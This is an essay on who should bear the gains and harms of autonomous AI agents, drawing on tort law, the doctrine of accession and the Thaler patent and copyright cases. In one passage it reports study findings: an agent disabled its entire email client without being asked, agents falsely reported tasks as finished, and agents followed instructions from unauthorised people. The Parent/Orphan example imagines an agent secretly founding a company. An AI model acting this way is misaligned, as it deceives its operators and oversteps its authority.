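# Should the owners of autonomous AI agents bear the consequences of everything the agents produce?

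## What would it mean for an owner to bear everything an agent produces?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software with little human direction. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent told to cut a firm's delivery costs can read the invoices, ask couriers for quotes, compare the replies and book the cheapest. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, similarly distinguishes systems that converse from systems that people give multi-step work to. The distinction is blurry in practice. In one week of June 2026, about a fifth of the exchanges in ChatGPT, the ordinary chatbot, used an outside tool, and about 40% of those in Codex did not.

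An agent can earn money, make things, agree to purchases and injure people without anyone deciding on that particular act. The law therefore needs a way to assign the results to a person, and the simplest is to assign all of them, good and bad, to the agent's owner.

The question is already a practical one because companies are deploying AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Agents can also run for a long time by themselves. In November, *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) described a night in which coding agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours, while another agent approved the plans and merged the finished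 work. Such runs were rare at the start of the year. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds at a stretch without a human stepping in, and that only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

### Who is who, and what comes out

Suppose Marta sells desk lamps online. She subscribes to an agent service, connects it to the shop's bank account, email and website, and tells it to keep the shop profitable. From then on the agent orders stock, writes listings, sets prices, pays suppliers and answers customers.

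The developer is whoever builds or trains the model or software an agent runs on. Marta's agent probably has two developers, a company that trained the language model and another that wrote the shopkeeping software around it. The operator is whoever sets an agent running, configures it and can stop it. Marta is the operator here. The owner is whoever holds the legal rights over the agent and its yield. If Marta trades in her own name, she is also the owner, but if she has set up a company, the company owns the agent and she operates it on the company's behalf. A user is someone who makes requests of the agent but cannot reconfigure it or shut it down, such as the student who packs parcels on Saturdays and asks it to reorder boxes, or a customer who asks for a refund.

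Authors use the word "owner" differently. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, file storage and control of their own virtual machines. The paper calls the person who configures an agent and can revoke its permissions the "owner". In Marta's shop, that person is the operator. The distinction between owner and operator matters a great deal when one firm runs an agent for another, though not in a one-woman business.

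Over a year, Marta's agent will earn money, write product descriptions and create pictures. It will also produce goods if it has a workshop assemble lamps to its own design. It may invent something, such as a bracket that keeps a lamp from tipping over. It will make contracts with suppliers and couriers, and it may start other agents, perhaps one to place advertisements, which will also bring in money and make mistakes. It may also harm outsiders, for example by copying a photographer's picture in a listing or sending a customer a damaging falsehood about a rival shop.

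Who gets the benefits is mainly a matter of property law, in a broad sense that includes copyright and patents. Under the old property rule of accession, the owner of a thing also owns what it yields, so a cow's owner owns her calf. Who pays for the harms is mainly a matter of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. The nearest old rule there is keeper liability, which in certain circumstances makes whoever keeps an animal pay for the harm it does. Contracts don't fit neatly under either heading. If Marta's agent orders 4,000 lamps that nobody wants, her loss is not a yield and she has not wronged anyone. Whether the order binds her depends on contract law.

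A legal system can treat an agent's gains and harms separately. It could give Marta all the profit and make her pay only for harm that her own carelessness caused. It could also make her pay for every injury and leave the agent's lamp designs free for anyone to copy. The view that the owner bears everything therefore combines a claim about gains with a separate claim about harms, and its supporters usually add that one justifies the other.

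### Paying for harm

Suppose the agent finds that deliveries at three in the morning are cheaper and tells a courier to leave a pallet of lamps outside the closed shop. A cyclist rides into the pallet in the dark and breaks her wrist. (The courier may be liable too; leave that aside.)

Under negligence, Marta owes the cyclist money only if she took less care than a reasonable shopkeeper would have. A reasonable shopkeeper might have restricted deliveries to opening hours or checked the agent's bookings once a week. If Marta took reasonable care, the cyclist bears the loss herself. Under strict liability, Marta pays no matter how carefully she supervised the agent.

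Both rules require causation. The cyclist has to show that she would not have fallen without the pallet, and that the link between the agent's instruction and her injury is close enough to count. Under strict liability she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove causation. This can be hard with AI systems, because it is often unclear why a system produced a given output. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) considers the difficulty familiar, since it can also be uncertain in medical malpractice cases whether the treatment made any difference to the patient, and courts have found ways to decide those cases.

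Economists also care who pays because it affects what owners choose to do. Suppose night deliveries save Marta £2,000 a year and cause, on average, £3,000 worth of injuries to passers-by. She will keep the deliveries if she pays for none of the injuries, leaving everyone taken together £1,000 a year worse off, but she will stop if she pays for all of them. Internalising a cost means making the person who decides bear it in this way. The same applies to benefits. If every rival can copy a new bracket the day it appears, Marta has less reason to run an agent that might invent one.

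### Why autonomy makes attribution harder

The results of most machines are easy to trace back to somebody. Herbosch's example is a vending machine, which a programmer has set to deliver a drink when a customer inserts a coin and presses a button. A spam filter that learns from examples, by contrast, develops its own criteria, so nobody wrote the rule by which it discards a particular email. Autonomy in Herbosch's sense means only that neither the developer nor the deployer has completely settled the system's behaviour in advance.

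When an AI system is an agent, its unplanned outputs are actions. One agent in Shapira and colleagues' experiment had to keep a piece of information confidential but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it, so it disabled its entire email client. No one had told it to do that, and doing so did not reliably remove the information. In other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise, so even an attentive operator who relied on the reports would have been misled.

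Negligence is hard to apply to acts like these. People are negligent when they fail to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen, but whether an act was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Marta could hardly have predicted a pallet on that pavement at that hour, but she could have predicted that an agent told to save money would eventually cut a corner at someone else's expense. Courts will find hardly anyone negligent if they describe the act narrowly, and almost everyone if they describe it broadly.

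The agent itself has nothing to pay with. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not, and that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled. Old cases such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* name an object as a party, but they let a court settle people's claims to the object and do not make it liable for anything. When an object does damage, lawyers trace the damage to a person, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal, or treat it as an act of God for which nobody is liable. Alexander and colleagues argue that this arrangement works best when people control the objects and can predict them, and agents weaken both conditions.

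Scholars disagree about how much this should worry us. Alexander and colleagues believe today's cases may be manageable while AI systems remain objects, but they expect much harder ones. Herbosch thinks legal scholars have exaggerated the novelty of AI and that tort law needs specific adjustments rather than an overhaul. On either view a person or a company has to pay, and the disagreement is over how easily existing rules identify the right one.

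### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this worry its name. The paper starts from the premise that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they controlled, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by providing a manual that sets out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a properly working candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

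A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory undermines the traditional practice of holding its operator or manufacturer responsible. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how difficult each kind of terrain was to cross and uses those records to steer. It drives into a hole, though the operator never commanded it to. The programmer can fairly reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover chose its route using data it gathered on Mars. In another of his examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child while galloping. The responsibility gap consists of cases like these, in which nobody had enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them, so blaming the operator or manufacturer offends our sense of justice. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face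 the gap.

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the argument is much stronger for moral responsibility. Under strict liability, a court can order someone to pay without blaming them. Matthias also observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. The cyclist can therefore be compensated even if nobody is to blame. The remaining objection is that it would be unfair to make Marta pay for something she could not control.

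Whether the accusation is justified depends on what she needed to control. She chose to run an agent, connect it to her bank account and let it book couriers without her approval, though she did not choose the pallet or the hour. Matthias defends people in her position by arguing that we cannot do without learning machines, but his examples are planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis, and a lamp shop can operate without one.

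His argument about supervision is stronger. Some machines, he argued, are too fast or too well informed for a person to check. Others would be pointless if a person had to watch them, because if every machine could have an expert at its side, nobody would need the machine. Something like this has since happened in offices. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the AI company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic is an extreme case, and some firms elsewhere seem to be growing more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of surveyed organisations with autonomous agents let them make certain changes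 to live systems with no human review, or plan to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier.

### The simple case on each side

The case for making owners bear everything starts with their decision to run an agent. Marta chose to run hers to earn money, she keeps that money, and she can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off. The cyclist had no say. Somebody must bear the cost of her broken wrist, and the agent cannot. If owners are liable only for carelessness, that cost will often fall on the cyclist, who has little chance of proving what went wrong inside a system she has never seen. Marta can buy insurance and include the premium in the price of her lamps. If owners collect all the gains and pay for all the harm, they have reason to run an agent only when it does more good than damage, and no judge has to decide how much supervision is reasonable for a technology that changes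 every few months.

But the owner may not be the person who could best have prevented the harm. The developer's training shaped the agent's behaviour, and the developer may be able to correct a fault in every copy at once, which Marta cannot do. An outsider may also have manipulated the agent; Shapira and colleagues found agents that followed instructions from people with no authority over them. If Marta alone pays, those better placed to prevent harm have less reason to do so. She also might not receive all the gains. Herbosch lists as a distinctive feature of AI that many of its benefits go to people other than those who pay for it. Owners who bore all the harm but received only part of the benefit would run fewer agents than everyone else would want. Even the gains Marta did receive might seem undeserved if the agent came up with the bracket while she was asleep, using abilities the developer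 gave it. Matthias's complaint about fairness applies most clearly to an owner who did everything right, who would owe the cyclist as much as one who never looked at the bookings.

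## How does property law give owners what their property yields?

Under accession, the owner of a cow also owns its calf, without having to show that she earned the calf or reached it first. Merrill, in *Accession and Original Ownership* (2009), defines accession as the principle that awards a new resource to the owner of the existing property most prominently connected with it. Marta would be relying on this principle if she claimed a bracket that her agent designed while she was asleep. Fagan, in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), argues that accession is generally the most efficient rule for autonomous AI with a traceable creator. The strength of that argument comes from older uses of the rule on farms, on riverbanks and in workshops.

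### One rule in many places

A calf belongs to the cow's owner even when somebody else owns the bull. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Accession* gives the Latin maxim, *partus sequitur ventrem*, "the offspring follows the womb". The rule is practical because everyone can see which cow gave birth, while the father may be uncertain, and because the cow's owner fed her through the pregnancy and risked losing her. An American treatise's section on *Accession* adds the exception that young born while an animal is out on hire belong to the hirer. Crops belong to the owner of the soil or to whoever rightfully possesses it, such as a tenant farmer.

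When a river deposits soil along a bank too slowly for anyone to notice, the new land belongs to the owner of the bank. If a flood instead tears a large piece from one farm and drops it against another, the second farmer doesn't own the piece until it has united with his land and plants have rooted in both, according to Hume's *Of the rules, which determine property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

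Under the doctrine of accession, a building generally belongs to whoever owns the land it stands on. Lawyers call such attachments fixtures. Smith (2014) argues in *The Elements of Possession* that accession also determines what counts as a single thing. The legs of a chair are part of the chair, so someone who buys the chair doesn't need a separate title to each leg.

The same pattern applies to yields that are not physical. Interest belongs to the owner of the money that earned it. Merrill gives this example, and Herstein repeats it in *Principles of First Title*, a reply to Merrill's article. Merrill also includes rights in derivative works, which are works based on earlier ones. A novelist's copyright lets her decide who may film her book, although she did not invent cinema. This is a weaker form of accession than the farmer's, because a studio that films the novel with her permission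 can own the film.

### What makes a connection prominent

Almost everything is connected with several things that people own. A calf comes from a cow, but also from a bull, a field and a winter's hay. A rule that assigns ownership by the most prominent connection needs some account of what makes a connection prominent.

Hume thought the explanation lay in the imagination. We acquire things by accession, he wrote, when they are closely connected with things we already own and are "inferior to them". The mind likes to add one relation to another. He imagines a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelling over bottles of Rhenish, Burgundy and port. An umpire would naturally give each man the wine of his own country. (Port is Portuguese, but the Spaniard gets it anyway.)

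The relative size of the two things also matters. Ruling Great Britain seems to give a title to the Orkneys, but nobody supposes that ruling the Orkneys gives a title to Great Britain. This was a problem for Hume, who believed that the imagination moves more easily from small things to great ones. He answered that we consider the two objects together, and that a person with a strong tie to the larger part seems to have a strong tie to the whole.

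When two people's property becomes inseparable, Hume gives the whole to the owner of the "most considerable part". A part can qualify because it lasts longer, is worth more, is more noticeable, takes up more space, or exists more independently. He admits that these qualities are largely unrelated and often conflict. Under Roman law, writing on someone else's paper went to the owner of the paper, but a painting on someone else's canvas went to the painter. Hume takes this difference as proof of the conflict, and leaves cases that people can't settle by imagination to each country's law.

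Smith gives a more practical reason for relying on prominence. He describes an experiment in which the economist Robert Sugden asked people to join a black circle to one of several scattered white circles, and promised a reward if they chose the same one as a partner they couldn't consult. The nearest circle was the obvious choice. Connections that everybody notices let strangers agree on who owns what without asking a court. Smith also cites the economist Yoram Barzel, who predicts that people will tend to give more control over an asset to whoever can most affect its average return. In simple cases both ideas lead to the same owner, since the person nearest a field is usually the one farming it.

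How useful a resource is can also change which connection determines who owns it. *Accession, Riparianism, and the Colorado Doctrine* compares rights to river water in the eastern and western United States. In the wet east, where river water is worth little, rights to it come with owning the land alongside. In the arid west, the water is property separate from the land, and landowners must allow other people's ditches to cross their land. Physical closeness cannot explain the difference, because water touches the bank in Colorado just as it does in Connecticut.

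### No race and no act of taking

First possession, the better-known way of giving an unowned thing its first owner, rewards an act. The usual teaching case is *Pierson v. Post* (New York, 1805), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Allocation*. Post was chasing a fox with hounds across waste land when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. The majority held that pursuit alone gave Post no property in the fox. Judge Tompkins feared endless quarrels if merely seeing or chasing an animal were enough to own it. Judge Livingston, dissenting, asked who would keep a pack of hounds if a "saucy intruder" could take the prize at the end of the day.

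Hume tells an older story about the same difficulty. Two Greek colonies hear of a deserted city, and each sends a messenger to claim it. The two messengers race, and the slower one, seeing that he will lose, throws his spear and sticks it in the gate before his rival arrives. Hume thought it impossible to say which colony owned the city.

The owner of a cow owns its calf without having to catch it, because accession requires no act of taking. As Merrill points out, accession also doesn't presuppose a commons open to everyone. It does require that someone already own something nearby. Post and Pierson were on waste land, so neither could claim the fox by owning the land. On a private estate, the landowner might have claimed it by accession.

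First possession and accession often work one after the other. *Original Assignment of Private Property* distinguishes possession of a stock of resources from possession of the flows that come out of it. Someone who captures a wild herd owns it by first possession, then owns every later calf by accession, without having to capture it. Lifshitz (2016), in *Rethinking original ownership*, argues that the law often allocates new resources through hybrids of the two rules, and uses wind energy as the example.

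### The case for efficiency

Merrill considers accession generally more efficient than first possession. Both rules pick out a single owner, and other people need to know very little to tell who that is. But accession spares people the effort of racing to claim something first. It also affects how well people look after what they have.

Suppose a farmer can spend £100 on a vet during a cow's pregnancy, which would raise the calf's expected value by £250. If she will own the calf, she calls the vet. But if calves belong to whoever ropes them first, and she expects to catch one in four, her expected gain falls to £62.50, so she doesn't call the vet. Meanwhile, her neighbours buy ropes and stay up at night to catch calves, without producing any more of them.

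The same reasoning covers losses. If the farmer skimps on hay and the calf is stillborn, she bears the loss. Merrill therefore describes accession as the principle by which property internalises the results of managing a resource, since it automatically assigns both gains and losses to the owner of the most prominently connected property. Because the assignment is automatic, no judge has to estimate how much of the calf's value came from the farmer's care.

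Merrill limits the efficiency claim to places where owners have broad powers over their property and their rights are securely enforced. A right to every calf is worth little where rustlers take most of them, and an owner with few powers over the cow can do little to improve her yield. The argument also weakens when the owner and the manager are different people. The exception for hired animals fits this view, because the hirer decides what the cow eats during the hire.

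However, accession by itself can make the farmer bear only losses to her own property. If her cow breaks through a fence and eats a neighbour's cabbages, the neighbour bears the loss unless a separate liability rule makes the farmer pay for it. Merrill's claim about internalisation is therefore strongest for the cow's health and the calf's value, and much weaker for damage to outsiders.

### When somebody else supplied the work or the materials

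Accession is harder to apply when a yield comes partly from another person's labour or goods. Roman lawyers named several such cases. *Accessio*, in its narrow sense, is joining a lesser thing to a greater one, as when a builder puts someone else's beam into a house. *Specificatio* is making a new thing out of someone else's material, such as wine from another person's grapes. *Confusio* is mixing liquids until nobody can tell them apart.

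*Confusio* has the easiest solution. If 60 litres of Anna's oil run into 40 litres of Ben's, they own the hundred litres together and divide them 60 to 40. Hume was amused that the Romans treated mixed grain differently. Each grain still belonged to its original owner, although in practice the two might have to divide the heap as they would the oil.

Two schools of Roman jurists disagreed for generations about *specificatio*, the making of a new thing from another person's material, such as a cup from another's metal or a ship from another's wood. The followers of Sabinus gave the product to the owner of the material, reasoning that matter outlasts any shape. The followers of Proculus gave it to the maker, reasoning that the shape makes it a cup or a ship. Justinian's lawyers adopted a compromise based on whether the product could be turned back into its material. The metal's owner therefore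 got the cup, which could be melted down, while the shipbuilder got the ship, which could not be turned back into trees.

The leading American decision, *Wetherbee v. Green*, rests on value instead. Justice Cooley wrote the opinion for the Michigan Supreme Court in 1871. Wetherbee had cut timber on other people's land and made it into hoops. He had bought permission from Sumner, a former co-owner of the land, after checking a record of title that still listed Sumner, and did not know that Sumner had sold his share. The standing timber was worth $25 and the hoops nearly $700. The landowners sued to recover the hoops themselves and won at trial, where the judge refused to hear Wetherbee's evidence of his good faith and of the timber's value.

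Cooley thought it wrong to give the landowners 28 times what they had lost when the trespass was an honest mistake. But the law generally lets owners reclaim their property from other people, even after someone has improved it, so he had to decide when that right ended. He gave most weight to how much each side had contributed to the value of the finished article, and nearly all the value of the hoops came from labour. He rejected a test based on whether the original material could be recognised, because a piece of wood might be traced into a church organ, and nobody would give the organ to the wood's owner. He also rejected chemical change as a test, since it may add hardly any value.

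The court ordered a new trial, at which Wetherbee could try to prove his good faith. If he succeeded, he would own the hoops and the landowners could claim only damages. Later accounts sometimes report incorrectly that he won the hoops.

Good faith matters partly because, if a deliberate trespasser could keep the hoops and pay $25, anyone could force a neighbour to sell timber at a price set by a court. Making the trespasser forfeit his labour gives him a reason to ask first. Cooley left the deliberate case open, but cited a New York decision in which a wilful taker had turned corn into whisky and the owner of the corn got the whisky. In 1882, the U.S. Supreme Court made the same distinction for damages in *Woodenware Co. v. United States*. A wilful taker of timber owes its full value at the time of the demand or lawsuit, while a mistaken taker can deduct the value his work added. On Wetherbee's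 figures, the wilful taker would owe about $700 and the mistaken taker about $25.

Waghorn concludes in *Specificatio's Raw Materials* that English law has no clear rule on whether the maker of a new thing owns it. Textbooks usually say that the maker does, and sometimes rely on the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, but Waghorn found that none of the three cases Blackstone cited establishes the rule. Those cases concerned planks, mixed hay, and boots made from someone else's leather. Scholars also disagree about what makes a thing new, and have proposed transformation, added value, chemical change and irreversibility as tests.

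These are all default rules. A leather supplier and a clothing maker can agree in advance who will own the jackets, and a court then interprets their contract instead of comparing what the leather and the stitching contributed.

### Rewarding people for what they already own

Herstein repeats two moral objections that Merrill had already conceded. Accession assigns ownership by status and luck rather than desert, and it makes the rich richer, since someone who already has forty cows gets most of the year's calves.

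Herstein also takes an example from Karl Marx. By long custom, German peasants gathered fallen branches in other people's forests, and they needed the wood to survive the winter. A nineteenth-century reform made this gathering a form of theft. Herstein interprets the reform as a change from first possession to accession, though he admits the reading is anachronistic. Fallen wood, which had belonged to whoever picked it up, now belonged to the owner of the trees. By Herstein's account, five-sixths of all criminal prosecutions in Prussia came to concern wood.

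Herstein's main point is about the cost of replacing one rule with another that people have not built their lives around. But the example also exposes a limit in the efficiency argument. The farmer's right to the calf encourages her to call the vet, whereas branches fall whether or not anyone owns them. When a yield hardly depends on what the owner does, giving it to the owner improves few decisions. (A landowner might have replied that gatherers were helping some of the branches to fall.)

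In the section of the *Treatise* called *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume concedes that accession and its companion rules "depend very much on chance" and often leave things with people whom they don't suit. He defends them by arguing that rules about who deserves or needs a thing lead to endless dispute, while a fixed rule keeps the peace and lets people trade afterwards. This is a good reason to have some fixed rule, though it doesn't much help people who have nothing to trade. First possession is no better at giving things to those who deserve them, since it favours people who are fast or happen to be nearby.

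The law of accession can also make someone the owner of a thing without giving them its full value. Dominiak (2024), in *Accession, Property Acquisition, and Libertarianism*, describes someone who dyes another person's wool, honestly believing it is his own. The wool's owner keeps the dyed wool but must compensate the dyer for the dye and the labour.

A deeper objection is that accession explains why the farmer owns the calf only if he already owns the cow, and his ownership of the cow needs explaining too. The chain of titles eventually leads back to an animal that somebody caught, or a field that somebody fenced or took by force. John Locke tried to supply a starting point by arguing that people own their labour and so come to own the unowned things they mix it with. Hume replied that this argument still relies on accession, reached by "a needless circuit", and that labour only alters a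 thing and isn't literally joined to it. He proposed instead that people forming a society would let everyone keep what they already held. That may stop them fighting, but it doesn't show that anybody's holding was just. Accession therefore passes on whatever was right or wrong with the earlier title. If a thief steals a cow, her later calf generally belongs to her true owner, but if the law upholds a bad title to the cow, it adds to the wrong by giving the holder her calves as well.

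### The offspring rule and slavery

Hume's examples of accession include the fruit of our gardens, the young of our cattle and "the work of our slaves". Slave law also applied the offspring rule to people. Roman jurists thought it absurd to class an enslaved woman's child as produce, like a lamb, yet they still gave the child to her owner. Under English law, a child's status had ordinarily followed the father's, but in 1662 the Virginia assembly enacted that children born in the colony would be enslaved or free according to their mother's condition. Many of the fathers were free Englishmen, so the choice of parent decided whether their children would be free.

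The rule that gave slaveholders the children of enslaved women had every feature that recommends the same rule for calves. The connection between mother and child was as prominent as a connection can be, witnesses could easily establish it, and nobody had to race to claim the child. The rule even internalised gains in Merrill's sense, because it gave slaveholders a financial interest in the births. None of this counts in its favour, since nobody had any right to own the mother or the child. A prominent connection can help to choose among rival owners, but it cannot show that anyone should own the new arrival, or that the title behind the claim was legitimate.

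## Does an agent's owner own what the agent makes?

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for two British patents, one on a food or drink container and one on a light beacon for emergencies. He said that an AI system called DABUS had devised both by itself, and he claimed the patents because he owned DABUS, as a farmer claims a calf because he owns the cow. He and his collaborators filed parallel applications around the world, hoping to establish that AI systems can invent and that their owners can patent the results.

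### The farmer's argument in court

The British applications failed at every stage, ending with the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Under the Patents Act 1977, a patent can go to the inventor, to someone whom a rule of law or an agreement entitled to the invention from the start, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Employers often qualify because the Act gives them inventions that employees make in the course of their duties. Thaler accepted that he did not employ DABUS, a machine that existed to invent things. He argued instead that accession was a rule of law, and that it gave him the inventions as the fruits of his machine. He also claimed them as their first possessor.

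Lord Kitchin, with whom the other four judges agreed, held that DABUS could not be an inventor because the Act requires a human one. Anyone else who receives a patent must claim through that human, so Thaler had nobody to claim through. Kitchin also held that accession did not apply, because it concerns new tangible property produced by existing tangible property. Thaler was claiming concepts for new devices and descriptions of how to put them into practice, and Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for extending the rule to those.

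The lack of an inventor was enough to defeat the claim, but that conclusion depends on the wording of one statute. The court agreed with a lower-court judge that Parliament would have to amend the Act before anyone could patent a machine's inventions, and it took no view on whether Parliament should. The point about tangible property applies beyond that statute, though Kitchin said little to support it. Merrill's examples of accession include interest on money and rights in derivative works, neither of which is tangible.

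A better reason for the same result is that accession chooses an owner for something that somebody will control anyway, such as a calf. But a thousand shops can use the same bracket design at once, and none of them can stop the others unless the law gives it the right to. So even if accession can settle who should hold a patent, we need some other reason to grant one.

The court assumed that DABUS had devised the container, and nobody investigated whether it had. Thaler never argued that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool", and Kitchin said the outcome might well have been different if he had. Whether an invention gets a patent can therefore depend on how the applicant describes his own part in it.

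### The American search for a human

Thaler also tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with the US Copyright Office. He named another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner. The Office refused, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges inferred this from many provisions taken together. Copyright vests in the author as soon as the work exists. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can be transferred only with the owner's signature, but machines don't have lives or signatures.

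The court also relied on a commission that Congress created in 1974, which concluded that a computer can do "only what it is directed to do". The court used this conclusion as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, so it doesn't matter for that purpose that it describes AI agents poorly.

Under US law, employers count as authors of works their staff create, so Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee. The court replied that an employer's copyright still begins with a work created by a human. Thaler had met the same obstacle in Britain, where he had no inventor to claim through. On March 2, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court could still take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines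 to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit left owners another way to get copyright. A work made with AI can be copyrighted if its author is the person who created, operated or used the system. Thaler argued that he was the author on this basis, but too late for the court to consider it. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect, since applicants can name a person as the author.

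That seems too hasty a conclusion for agents. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he is suing because the Copyright Office refused to register it. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the result. The government answers that his prompts were only ideas, and that Midjourney made the expressive choices. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still undecided in July. Even if Allen wins, Marta's claim to her agent's pictures is much weaker than his, because an instruction to keep the shop profitable doesn't describe any picture.

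Patents raise the same difficulty. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases held that only natural persons can be inventors. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies that holding and compares AI systems to laboratory equipment. A human must have conceived the invention, which requires "a specific, settled idea" of the solution, not just a general goal or research plan. The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that had borrowed a test for joint inventors, which the office now applies only when several people worked on an invention. Rich and Borella (2025) think the underlying law hasn't changed and that the guidance only tells examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents.

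"Keep the shop profitable" is clearly a general goal. When Marta wakes up and reads the drawing of the bracket, she will have a complete idea of it, but the idea will have come from the agent. If she says so in her patent application, it will fail. If she names herself as the inventor, it might well succeed, because the patent office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. A rival could challenge the patent later, perhaps using the agent's logs to show that she was asleep. It becomes harder for an owner to take credit for an agent's work as the agent does more by itself and keeps better records.

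### Britain's exception, for the time being

Since 1988, British copyright law has had a rule for works without a human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the author of a computer-generated text, picture or piece of music is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this will usually be the person who typed the prompt. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, and courts there have hardly tested them.

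Under section 9(3), Marta would probably count as the author of her agent's product descriptions because she made the arrangements for creating them, not because she owns the agent. If she paid another firm to configure and run the agent, that firm might be the author, and she would need a contract to get the copyright.

The section also contains a contradiction. It covers only original works, and the courts have since defined originality as the author's own intellectual creation, bearing a personal touch. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could bear a personal touch. The government doubts that a court would find the section meaningless, since Parliament plainly intended it to do something, but no case shows what effect it has.

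In March the government proposed to abolish this protection unless evidence of its value emerged. Of the people who answered the relevant questions in its online survey, 78% did not want to keep it. Seven months later a committee chair complained in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that ministers had still not said what regulatory action they would take on AI and copyright. Section 9(3) therefore remains in force for now.

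Abolition would affect some works more than others. British law protects sound recordings and films even if making them took no creativity, so a recording of birdsong gets much the same protection as a recording of a song. If Marta's agent made a video of a lamp and wrote a paragraph about it, she could lose the copyright in the paragraph but keep the copyright in the video.

### Parent and Orphan

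Agents can also start other agents, and those may go into business. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent started without human instruction. Cowen thinks this would be bad, because people could renounce their AI systems and keep using their services tax-free. Fagan replies that such an agent already has an owner under ordinary property law.

In his example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a tool called Orphan AI, which searches a patent database for inventions that could link existing ones. Parent's employees file for the patents, and Orphan AI markets the licences. Parent has also told it, in general terms, to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI finds more linking inventions that nobody has filed for, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc., and uses them to make and sell medical diagnostic software. Orphan AI keeps the algorithm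 secret, and Orphan, Inc. earns a great deal of money.

Existing American law would probably prevent this, since a corporation needs human directors. A limited liability company that loses all its members may be able to carry on for 90 days, but it is uncertain whether it could continue after that. Fagan assumes that the law has changed, so that he can ask who ought to own Orphan, Inc. and its profits, and he answers that Parent should.

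He relies partly on Parent's patents, which he says Orphan, Inc. is infringing. But by his own description, nobody has filed patent applications for these inventions, and after *Thaler v. Vidal*, Parent could patent them only if one of its employees had conceived them. He therefore has to rely mostly on accession.

Fagan finds that no traditional case of accession quite fits. Unlike a newborn calf, which needs its mother, Orphan, Inc. doesn't need Parent. Crops depend on the soil around them and eventually spoil, and fixtures and river deposits touch the owner's land, while a spawned agent can run indefinitely on a distant server. A film resembles the novel it came from, but a diagnostics business may have nothing in common with the patent-search tool it grew out of.

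These differences matter less than they seem. A calf stops needing its mother within months and the farmer still owns it, so his ownership can't depend on the calf's need for its mother. A spawned agent may also closely resemble its parent if both run on the same model. Cowen's suggestion has a similar weakness, since a farmer owns a calf whether or not he planned the pregnancy.

Fagan thinks the closest comparison is with goods that combine two people's contributions, where the law favours whoever supplied the more valuable part. Orphan AI contributed something like labour by finding the inventions and marketing the product. Parent contributed Orphan AI itself, which Fagan considers the greater contribution because Orphan AI could have done nothing without it. He concedes that Orphan AI does better on one of Hume's tests, which favours the part that exists more independently. Since the two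 rationales conflict, he chooses the one that does more for social welfare.

### When the agent does nearly all the work

*Wetherbee v. Green* is an awkward precedent for Parent. The landowners' timber was as indispensable to the hoops in that case as Parent's programming was to the diagnostic software. Cooley was nevertheless prepared to give the hoops to an honest trespasser, because the trespasser's labour accounted for most of their value. If an agent does nearly all the work, the same reasoning favours whoever supplied that work.

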